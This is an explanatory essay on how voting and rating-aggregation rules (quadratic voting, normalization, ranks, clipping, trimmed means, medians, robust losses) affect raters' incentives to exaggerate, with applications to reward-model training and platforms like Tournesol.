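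Their rule avoids Vera's problem because citizens answer a different question. The government proposes a quantity of each public good, citizens say how much they would like to change it, and the government revises the proposal until the requested changes cancel out. If Nora is happy with the library but wants a bigger pool, she answers truthfully by putting all her points on the pool. Vera was asked how good each answer was, so her report of 50, 50, 0, 100 and 50 is false. It would have been truthful if the developers had shown her the current scores and asked which ones to change.

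Equal points also have a drawback, because a person who cares passionately about every issue gets no more of them than a person who hardly cares about any. Tideman and Plassmann point out that Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule balances costs and benefits measured in points, which would match costs and benefits in money only if a point were worth the same amount of money to everyone.

*Quadratic voting* uses money instead. In the version by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, people choosing between two policies can buy any number of votes, with x votes costing x² euros. Each person receives an equal share of what the others pay. If p is the chance that one more vote decides the result, and the preferred policy is worth V euros to a voter, another vote is worth pV and costs 2x. The voter therefore buys votes until the two are equal, which happens at pV/2 votes.

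Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. Someone with 100 euros at stake buys 0.05 votes for a quarter of a cent, and someone with 300 euros at stake buys 0.15 votes for 2.25 cents. In a larger electorate p would be smaller and everyone would buy fewer votes, but still in the ratio of 1 to 3. Nobody has a reason to go to an extreme, however small their influence, because the price falls towards zero along with the number of votes. The result depends on everyone having the same belief about p. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the procedure to several alternatives. People can support or oppose each one, and they pay the rest of the group the square of the intensity they express.

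Under quadratic voting, a voter pays the square of the number of votes she casts, and she can keep her money if she hardly cares. Z-scores also limit a rater through the squares of her scores, but Vera can't choose a smaller total when she cares less, because her squared z-scores always add up to 5 unless she gives every answer the same score.

### Ranks and burying

Converting scores to ranks limits the rater further. Vera can say that E is better than D, but not that it is far better. *ReasonEdit* (2026) uses ranks to train a reward model for image editing. Its annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers considered too coarse and unevenly distributed for z-scores to suit. They converted each annotator's scores to percentiles, placing tied scores at the midpoint of their range, and averaged the percentiles across annotators. They then mapped the averages onto a bell curve,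 so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

With ranks, the set of scores is fixed, and the rater only decides which answer gets each score. The sum of gₖsₖ is largest when answers with higher g get higher scores, so a strategic rater ranks the answers by g. In the example where the other raters preferred C to D, Vera would put D first and C last.

Under the Borda count, each place is worth one point more than the place below it, so a rater can hurt a strong rival to their favorite by ranking it below answers that have no chance. Voting theorists call this *burying*. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank A first and B second, and the other 40 rank B first and A second. A leads by 20 points. If there are three answers, a B supporter who moves A from second place to last takes one point from A, so 21 of the 40 would have to do it for B to win. If there are ten answers, the same move takes eight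 points from A, so three supporters would be enough.

Adding poor answers to the list therefore makes burying both more powerful and more dangerous. If all 100 raters bury their rival and happen to put the same poor answer second, that answer wins with 800 points, against 540 for A and 360 for B, even though every rater preferred both A and B to it.

### Matching an expected distribution

Under the right conditions, forcing people to spread out their reports can still make those reports almost honest. The best-known result is in Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007).

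In the first example, two people choose between two options. Each person may prefer either option, strongly (2) or mildly (1), and all four possibilities are equally likely. They want to pick the option that gives the greater total satisfaction. If they make only one decision, anyone with a mild preference will claim a strong one, so the claims can't be used to tell strong preferences from mild ones.

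Suppose they face 100 such decisions, and each person must report each of the four possibilities exactly 25 times. A person who claims a strong preference on a minor matter has one fewer strong claim to use on something important. Reporting a mild preference as strong and a strong one as mild would win some ties the person hardly cares about, but lose others they care about more. The best strategy is therefore to be as truthful as the quota allows.

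The quota forces a few lies, because a person's real preferences will rarely divide into exactly 25 of each. On average, about 7 of the 100 reports have to be false, and with 10,000 decisions about 70 would, or 0.7%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version for any number of people. As the number of decisions grows, all equilibria bring people close to the satisfaction they would have had if everyone had been honest, and even coalitions can gain almost nothing by manipulating their reports. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected the definition of "approximately truthful". The number of lies can be somewhat higher than the original definition allowed, but their share still shrinks to zero.

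The theorem assumes that the decisions are independent copies of one another, that people's preferences are independent, and that the organisers know how often each preference occurs. The target rule must also be one that no other rule could improve on for everyone. An average can meet this condition because it minimises the total squared distance between the decision and the members' ideal points.

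Percentile ranks work like one of these quotas, because a rater with 100 answers has to use each percentile once. If she can't predict how the others will score any particular answer, she does best to rank the answers honestly. Jackson and Sonnenschein likewise assume that a person doesn't expect the others' reports to differ much from one decision to the next. But a rater who recognises an answer on a divisive political question expects the others to score it differently from the rest, and the quota doesn't discourage her from ranking it far lower than she thinks it deserves.

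### Padding and short lists

A rater who chooses which answers to rate can also gain influence by rating more of them. The squares of K z-scores add up to K, so the total grows with the number of answers she rates. If she gives one answer 100 and all the others 50, the z-score of the favoured answer is √(K − 1), which is 2 when she rates five answers and 10 when she rates 101. Rating 96 more answers that she doesn't care about therefore multiplies her effect on the favoured one by five. Developers could prevent this by giving every rater the same total, however many answers she rates, as Hylland and Zeckhauser did with points, but conscientious people who rate many answers would then have less influence on each.

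Stretching each rater's scores to a fixed range rewards the opposite trick, which is to leave out bad answers so that the others stay far apart. If Vera rates only D and E, they become 0 and 1. If she also rates a nonsensical answer and honestly gives it 0, D becomes 0.82 and E stays at 1.

Normalization works poorly when a rater scores only a few answers, even if the rater is honest. Someone who rates two answers always gets z-scores of −1 and 1, whether the original scores were 50 and 51 or 0 and 100. Someone who rates only one answer has a standard deviation of zero, so they have no usable z-score.

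Rescaling can also erase real differences. If one rater sees excellent answers and another sees poor ones, mean-centring makes the two sets look equally good. *ELQA* acknowledges a related limitation, that z-scores ignore which answers belong to the same question. The same problem could arise in HelpSteer3-Preference, where one company's raters gave stronger preference labels than another's. Normalization would help if this was just a habit, but it would remove useful information if the prompts those raters saw had clearer winners.

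*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that rescaling each rater's scores can ruin the result even if all raters are honest and agree completely. In a simplified version of its example, items are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 300, and each rater scores the first two items and one other. Each rater's scores are then stretched to run from 0 to 1. One rater's scores for items worth 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and another's for items worth 1, 2 and 300 become 0, 0.003 and 1, so the item worth 3 ties with the item worth 300. The theorem covers z-scores as well as fixed ranges, and both means and medians of the rescaled scores. Adding raters doesn't help, because rescaling removes the information about scale before the scores are combined.

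### Rescaling raters against one another

Allouah and colleagues' solution, Mehestan, compares raters on the items they have in common. Suppose four items are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. One rater scores the first three and another scores the last three, each on a private scale. Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first rater and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. Both raters put the second and third items 2/3 apart, so their scales already match, but the second rater's scores for these items are 1/3 lower. Adding 1/3 to all of the second rater's scores gives 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3 for the four items, which are spaced in the same proportions as their true values.

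This gives a malicious rater a new way to cheat, by choosing scores that shrink another rater's scale until that rater seems almost indifferent. Mehestan therefore limits how much any rater can affect both another's scale and the final scores. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, it recovered the true scores well when raters had enough items in common, while stretching each rater's scores separately and taking medians did not. With very few ratings, the simpler method did better because raters had too few items in common for Mehestan to work well. Mehestan also performed poorly when the researchers added malicious raters and removed the limits on influence. They leave open whether raters could gain by misreporting strategically.

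Tournesol, a public platform for recommending YouTube videos, uses an adapted version. Its users compare two videos at a time and mark on a scale from −10 to 10 which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the platform turns these comparisons into scores. By the paper's September 2024 revision, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, or about 19 per user.

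Tournesol selects the 100 sufficiently trusted users who have compared the most videos, and adjusts other people's scales to match theirs. Most users have rated too little for it to compare everyone with everyone else, which would also be too slow for its small server. The method gives these very active users extra influence, but limits how far any one of them can move another user's scale.

Tournesol next adjusts for what people choose to rate. Users mostly compare videos they think are good, so the average rated video is probably better than a random one from YouTube. The platform shifts the scores so that only about 15% of rated videos fall below zero, the default score for a video nobody has rated.

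Finally, Tournesol divides all the scores by a common measure of spread, a distance from the middle that covers about 90% of the scores. It does not use the standard deviation because many scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, and a few such scores could determine the scale for everyone. Hoang and colleagues tested the whole system on simulated users and report that several active users welcomed the change, but they did not study whether people adapt their comparisons to it.

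### Tests with AI feedback

Researchers often normalize ratings of AI systems. In *QoNext* (2025), for example, more than 70 people gave 15,768 ratings of AI answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores, rescaled them to the 1-to-5 range, and averaged them. By contrast, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports that developers training reward models usually pool all raters' preferences without correcting for how each person uses the scale.

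Raj tested such a correction on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each rater, he fitted the line

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset.

A high slope means that the rater spreads scores widely, and a high offset means that the rater is generous. A line fitted to only six or seven scores is unreliable, so Raj moved each rater's line towards the average line, a method statisticians call *shrinkage*. The less informative the rater's own data were, the further Raj moved the line. For example, if a rater's own slope is 3, the average slope is 1 and the rater's data get a quarter of the weight, the adjusted slope is 1.5.

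| Method | Typical error in predicting a rater's score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| One line for all raters | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line, and it beat the separate lines for 77% of the 1,394 raters. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which suggests that differences in generosity among PRISM raters matter more than differences in how far they stretch the scale. Raj also checked whether developers could adjust for groups instead of individuals, but age, region, education and politics explained almost nothing about how people used the scale. Shrinkage made predictions worse for two of the three reward models built on the Llama family and trained to predict coherence.

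The correction left the reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers unchanged at 68.3%, as expected, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the answers. The size of the gaps between scores can still matter in training. In a further test, a language model trained on uncorrected scores deteriorated once it had moved far enough from its starting point, while one trained on corrected scores did not.

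These tests measure differences in how people use a scale, and none of them gave raters a reason to respond to the normalization. The earlier example of 100 raters can show how they might. In that example, the loss weighted mild preferences by 1 and strong ones by 3, and ten exaggerators turned the formal answer's defeat into a 65–55 win. Suppose each rater labels ten pairs, everyone else marks only mild preferences, and the developers divide each rater's strength labels by that rater's average. If the ten exaggerators mark every pair as strong, their labels fall to 1 and the formal answer loses again. But if they save "much better" for the one pair they care about, their average strength is 1.2, that label counts as 2.5, and the formal answer wins by 60 to 55.

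## Limiting each report's pull: clipping, trimming and medians

Normalization adjusts one rater's scores at a time. Developers can also compare all the scores for one answer and limit how far any one of them moves the result. They can cap extreme scores at a fixed value (clipping), drop them (trimming), or take the median. Of these, only the median removes the reason to exaggerate, but the result then doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

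### Clipping

Clipping replaces every score above a chosen maximum with that maximum, and every score below a chosen minimum with that minimum. If the developers clip scores to a range of width R, someone with weight w can move the average by at most wR.

With clipping, the best report is still as extreme as the rule allows. Suppose one of a million raters wants the average to be 0.6, and the others average 0.5. If the developers clip scores to between 0.25 and 0.75, she does best by reporting 0.75 or higher. This moves the average 0.00000015 closer to 0.6 than an honest report would. On the full scale, exaggerating would move it 0.0000004 closer, so clipping reduces her gain from exaggerating but doesn't remove it.

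The choice of limits can still matter a great deal for the group. Renault and Trannoy recommend a narrower range when the average taste is near one end of the scale, because people with central ideal points then have too much power. Suppose five taxpayers decide what share of a fund goes to a theatre, and the rest goes to a hospital.

| | Ideal share | Equilibrium report on a scale from 0 to 1 | Equilibrium report if the maximum is 0.5 |
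|---|---|---|---|
| First taxpayer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

On the full scale, the two theatre lovers together add 1.15 to their honest reports, while the other three can subtract only 0.05. The cap reduces the theatre lovers' addition to 0.15, which lowers the strategic bias from 0.22 to 0.02. All five still report one end or the other of the permitted range, so the cap hasn't made anyone more honest.

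The cap works here because whoever set it knew that the group leaned towards the hospital. If all five came to want 0.8 for the theatre, the outcome would be stuck at 0.5. Narrow limits can also hide information when each report contains facts that nobody else has, as with the three ferry directors.

Developers could avoid guessing by taking the limits from the data, for example by clipping at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores. But then the exaggerators help set the limits. If a tenth of raters report 1, the 95th percentile is 1 and clipping leaves their scores unchanged.

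### Dropping the highest and lowest

Figure skating has used a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores, and the benchmark interest rate LIBOR has used one that drops the top and bottom quarters. Louis and colleagues prove that strategic participants still report extremes under a trimmed mean, although many people believe that trimming protects the result from manipulation because an extreme report no longer counts.

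Any number can be a Nash equilibrium outcome under a trimmed mean, as under the median. Louis and colleagues therefore look for a *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition can change its reports to get an outcome that all its members prefer. They prove that one always exists when the number of participants n is odd, and that its outcome is unique. In this equilibrium, unless the rule trims all the way to the median, everyone who wants less than the outcome reports 0 and everyone who wants more reports 1.

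The outcome is again the median of the ideal points and n − 1 fixed values. If the rule drops t reports at each end, the fixed values are

(k − t)/(n − 2t), for k from 1 to n − 1,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Each is the trimmed mean that results when k people report 1 and the rest report 0. Louis and colleagues give an example with ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85.

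| Rule | Fixed values | Outcome if all are honest | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 (one of many) | 0.25 |

Dropping one report at each end protects the group against a lone exaggerator at the edge, but not against two on the same side. When everyone reports honestly, the trimmed mean is 0.35. The person who wants 0.65 can gain by reporting 1. The rule then drops the 1 and counts the 0.85 it had been dropping, which raises the outcome to 0.42. The person who wants 0.85 had nothing to gain from exaggerating while her report was being dropped. Now that it counts, she can lift the outcome to 0.47 by raising it to 1. The three people on the low side can respond in the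 same way.

Louis and colleagues also prove that more trimming never moves the equilibrium outcome away from the median ideal point or towards the middle of the scale. With honest reports, it can do both. If the ideal points are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, honest reports give 0.33 under the mean, 0.22 under the trimmed mean and 0.30 under the median. The equilibrium outcomes are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, respectively. An organiser who wants strategic participants to reach an outcome near the middle of the scale may therefore do best not to trim.

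In a very large group, the formula for the fixed values turns into an equation like the one for the plain average. If the rule drops a share τ of the reports at each end, the outcome solves

y = (1 − F(y) − τ)/(1 − 2τ).

The table applies it to the earlier example in which F(y) = √y and the true mean is 0.333.

| Share dropped at each end | Outcome if all are honest | Equilibrium outcome | Difference |
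|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.303 | 0.367 | 0.064 |
| 25% | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| 40% | 0.253 | 0.293 | 0.040 |
| All but the median | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Moderate trimming widens the gap between the honest and strategic outcomes in this example. It lowers the honest outcome by dropping sincere high reports, but 38% of the group report 1 under the plain average, so dropping a tenth of the reports still leaves many exaggerated ones.

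The theorem assumes that participants know one another's ideal points, but raters don't have this information. Participants were also told one another's ideal points in the Cyprus experiment, where dropping the highest and lowest votes hardly reduced misreporting.

### Medians with fixed ballots

Moulin studied strategy-proof rules, under which no one can gain by misreporting, for people who have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal points. He showed that if such a rule also treats everyone alike and never chooses an outcome when all could agree on a better one, it must be the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed ballots. Every rule of this form also has these properties, so choosing one only requires deciding where to put the fixed ballots. If they are all at 0, the rule selects the lowest report. If half are at 0 and half at 1, they cancel out and leave the ordinary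 median.

Under all of these rules, no one can gain by misreporting, for the same reason. Suppose we sort the fixed ballots together with every report except one person's, and the two middle numbers are a and b. If that person's report lies between a and b, it becomes the outcome. If it is lower than a, the outcome is a, and if it is higher than b, the outcome is b. The person can therefore get any outcome from a to b, and an honest report always gives the one nearest to their ideal point. For example, if the others report 0.05, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 under the ordinary median, someone who wants 0.15 can get anything from 0.25 to 0.65, and reporting 0.15 gives 0.25, the closest of these.

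When the decision is an average, a person can also choose from a range of outcomes, but to get the one they want they have to report a different number.

The ordinary median can ignore a large minority. In the earlier example, where 51% wanted 0 and 49% wanted 1, it gave 0. Adding evenly spaced fixed ballots, which reproduce the equilibrium outcome of the average, would give 0.49. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), no other choice of fixed ballots divides a budget between two projects in proportion to their support when each person wants all the money to go to one of them. A group deciding on one number can therefore treat its members proportionally without giving any of them a reason to misreport what they want.

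### Several quantities at once

Moulin called an extension to two dimensions a difficult goal. The obvious approach, taking the median of each quantity separately, may give results that don't fit together. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give the example of three people who each want to spend a whole budget on a different project. The median for every project is zero, so the group would spend nothing. Zero medians can't be scaled up to fit the budget, and Puppe and Rollmann found that scaling can reward misreporting where it is possible.

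*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* instead moves the fixed ballots until the medians add up to the budget. One version adds n + 1 extra ballots to those of n people, at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, capped at 1 (the whole budget), and t rises from zero. For the three people who each wanted to split 100 euros equally between a different pair of projects, the ordinary medians added up to 150 euros. When t reaches one sixth, the extra ballots are at 0, 17, 33 and 50 euros, every project's median is 33, and the budget balances. No one can gain by misreporting if people measure their dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between what they want for each project and what it gets.

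Where there is no budget to balance, machine learning researchers often use the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is. Under the average, the force grows with the distance between the report and the outcome.

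*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report directly away from the geometric median doesn't change the outcome. A voter therefore gains nothing by simply exaggerating, but can still change the direction in which their report pulls the outcome.

Suppose three neighbours are choosing a place for a bus stop. One wants it at the crossroads, Walter wants it 4 km north of there, and the third wants it extremely far to the east. If all three report honestly, the stop ends up 2 km north and 1.15 km east of the crossroads, 2.31 km from where Walter wants it. If Walter asks for 6 km north instead, the stop moves to 3 km north and 1.73 km east, 2 km from where he wants it. By reporting honestly, he left the stop about 15% further away than it had to be.

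El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in other arrangements, so the geometric median isn't even approximately strategy-proof in their sense. They do find a limit on the gain for a very large group whose reports are independent draws from the same smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The limit depends on how sharply the total distance to the reports curves upwards around the outcome. If it curves equally in every direction, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the group grows. If the curvature in the sharpest direction is four times that in the gentlest, the limit on the gain is between 25% and 300%.

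A single voter in a large group can hardly move the outcome, so only someone whose ideal point is already very close to it can cut the remaining distance by a large percentage. The uneven curvature arises when a group is polarized, with most reports stretched out along one line. A strategic voter does best to report something closer to that line than their true opinion. The greater worry is that if many voters do this, the reports become even more stretched out, which strengthens the incentive. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that voters could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one.

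They propose weakening everyone's pull along the divisive direction by rescaling the space before taking the geometric median. They prove that the right rescaling would make honesty safe, in the limit of many voters, for a voter with given priorities, but leave open how to find it and whether it always exists. Taking a separate median of each quantity is still safer if the quantities can vary independently. They cite a proof by Kim and Roush that in two dimensions, only separate medians with fixed ballots added are strategy-proof, treat everyone alike and respond continuously to the reports. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs also takes separate medians, so it needs features that developers can adjust independently.

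### When only a few people rate an item

A median offers no protection if only one person has rated an item, because that person's score is the median. This is a serious problem on platforms with millions of items, where a manipulator can look for ones that no honest person has rated. Allouah and colleagues therefore want a rule under which adding or removing one rater never changes an item's score by more than a chosen amount L, a condition that neither the mean nor the median meets.

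Their *quadratically regularized median* does. It is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + … + |z − sₙ|.

The absolute gaps pull z towards the median, and the first term pulls it back towards zero, the default score. Setting the slope to zero gives

z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z),

unless z comes to rest exactly on somebody's score. With L at 0.1, one rater who gives an item 10 raises it only to 0.1. Thirty such raters raise it to 3, and it takes 100 of them to reach 10. As L grows, the rule approaches the ordinary median.

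For a single item, this is a median with fixed ballots at −nL, −(n − 2)L and so on up to nL, so raters have no more reason to misreport than under Moulin's rules. But a small group can't get the result it wants even if it is unanimous, as with the 30 raters who all wanted 10. Allouah and colleagues' full system, Mehestan, also rescales raters' scores against one another before taking these medians, and whether that step rewards misreporting is an open question.

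The rescaling uses a different rule, which clips the scores to a window around a regularized median and then averages them. The window widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and L is 0.1, the window covers every score once there are 800 of them, and the rule then gives exactly the mean. Each person's influence stays below the limit, but if people used this rule to vote directly, those in a large group would have the same reason to exaggerate as under the plain average.

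A small L also requires many raters. Allouah and colleagues guarantee that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion if every item has more than

(8/L) × (largest difference between items/smallest difference)²

raters, and every two raters have at least two items in common that both scored differently. With L at 0.1 and a ratio of 10, that is 8,000 raters per item. They don't know whether a better method could get by with fewer.

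### Squared and absolute error

Developers who fit a reward model to numerical ratings also decide how strongly each rating pulls on the fitted score when they choose a loss. Under squared error, a rating's pull is proportional to its distance from the fitted score, so a rater who exaggerates pulls harder. Under absolute error, each rating pulls the score toward itself with a force of 1 at any distance, so the pulls balance at the median, where as many ratings lie above the score as below it.

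The *Huber loss* acts like squared error for ratings within a threshold distance of the fitted score and like absolute error for ratings further away. In effect, it clips each rating to a window around the fitted score. The table applies all three losses to the five ideal points from the trimming example, with a Huber threshold of 0.2.

| Loss | Fitted score if all are honest | Fitted score in equilibrium |
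|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Huber | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Absolute error | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the Huber loss, people inside the window can still pull harder by exaggerating until they reach its edge. Once everyone is pulling as hard as possible, only the number of people on each side matters, so the result is the median. If raters are honest, the result is closer to the mean. A developer who chooses this loss is assuming that most raters are honest, but if they aren't, the result is little worse than with absolute error.

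Absolute error is much less useful for the simple labels that most reward models learn from. Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of chatbot messages. If a heart counts as 1 and no heart as 0, the median is 0 for practically every type of message, so a model fitted by absolute error would learn nothing about what people love. If 51 of 100 raters prefer one answer to another, the median vote is 1, the same as if all 100 did. The average reflects the margin, and a rater can't exaggerate a binary vote anyway.

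The guarantee for the median also covers only one score at a time. A real reward model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so a rater who cares about several of them faces a decision with many dimensions, like Walter and the bus stop. Under absolute error, moving a label further from the fitted score on the same side still doesn't increase its pull, but moving it to the other side might help the rater on a different prompt.

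### Robust methods in AI training

Ordinary reward modelling already limits exaggeration in a crude way. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) points out that developers typically ask raters for graded judgments, reduce them to two or three levels, and then in effect average those levels. This reduction clips every strong preference to the same size as a weak one, but loss functions that use strength labels remove that limit.

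NVIDIA's method of averaging the three most similar strength labels for each pair is a kind of trimming. But if three of five raters mark a mild preference as "much better", the method drops the other two raters' honest labels.

Some recent proposals use robust averages to combine judgments from AI models. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes a training method that gives each pair of answers its own temperature, a setting that controls how training treats the pair. Developers can combine temperatures suggested by several AI models using a median, a trimmed mean or a Huber-type estimate. The stated purpose is to guard against a model that occasionally suggests an extreme value, which is a problem of error rather than strategic exaggeration.

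*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) tests manipulation in a system where evaluators score the outputs of language models and the combined scores determine rewards. Raising the level of a "strategic" attack from 0 to 0.8 lowered the average reward by 2.2% under the mean and by 0.8% under the median or the trimmed mean.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to evaluators who had been close to the consensus, but this did no better than the plain mean against the same attack. The manipulated scores help form the consensus, so manipulators who stay fairly close to it can keep their weight. Many evaluators' weights can also rise to the maximum, which makes the weighted mean more like the plain one.

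This is good evidence that medians and trimmed means resist a given set of bad scores. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because the comparison applies the same types of attack to every rule. Louis and colleagues' theorem is about participants who adapt to the rule, and against them the trimmed mean should do worse than the median. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests defending reward models by changing both the loss and how developers collect feedback. This seems sensible, because a robust loss can do little about who chooses to give feedback.

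### What a sincere minority loses

None of these methods distinguishes an exaggerated score from a sincere one. In the example of the college admissions chatbot, information about a grant was worth 10 points to each of 20 students and −1 to each of the other 80. The table shows the result each method gives when all the students score honestly.

| Method | Combined score for mentioning the grant |
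|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 |
| Clipping to between −5 and 5 | 0.2 |
| Clipping to between −2 and 2 | −0.4 |
| Dropping the highest and lowest 10% | 0.4 |
| Dropping the highest and lowest 20% | −1 |
| Median | −1 |

With mild clipping or trimming, the result is still to mention the grant. With stronger versions or the median, the result is to leave it out, as the 80 students who find the mention slightly annoying would prefer, even though the others would gain far more from it than these 80 would lose.

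But this comparison assumes that the students would report honestly under the mean. If each of them wants the combined score to match their own, the majority can easily cancel the minority's influence. The scale runs from −10 to 10, and the 20 are already at the top, so they can't report anything higher. The other 80 only have to report −3.75 instead of −1 to bring the mean down to −1, which is also the median. Switching to the median therefore hurts the minority only if the majority would have been honest under the mean, but in that case it hurts them a great deal. Since the 80 students hardly care about the outcome, even a small reason not to lie might keep them honest, and then the mean is much better for the group.

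The harm can be even greater when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose 100 raters score an answer about a medicine. Five of them are pharmacists, who notice that it recommends a dangerous dose and give it −10. The other 95 like its clear style and give it 2. A duller but safe answer gets 1.5 from everyone. The mean of the dangerous answer is 1.4, so the safe one wins narrowly. Under the median, or if the developers drop the top and bottom 5% of scores, the dangerous answer scores 2 and wins. Trimming removes the pharmacists' scores just as it would remove those of five trolls. A developer who wants to use a robust average without losing such warnings has to collect them separately, for example by asking qualified raters whether each answer is safe and rejecting any they judge unsafe.
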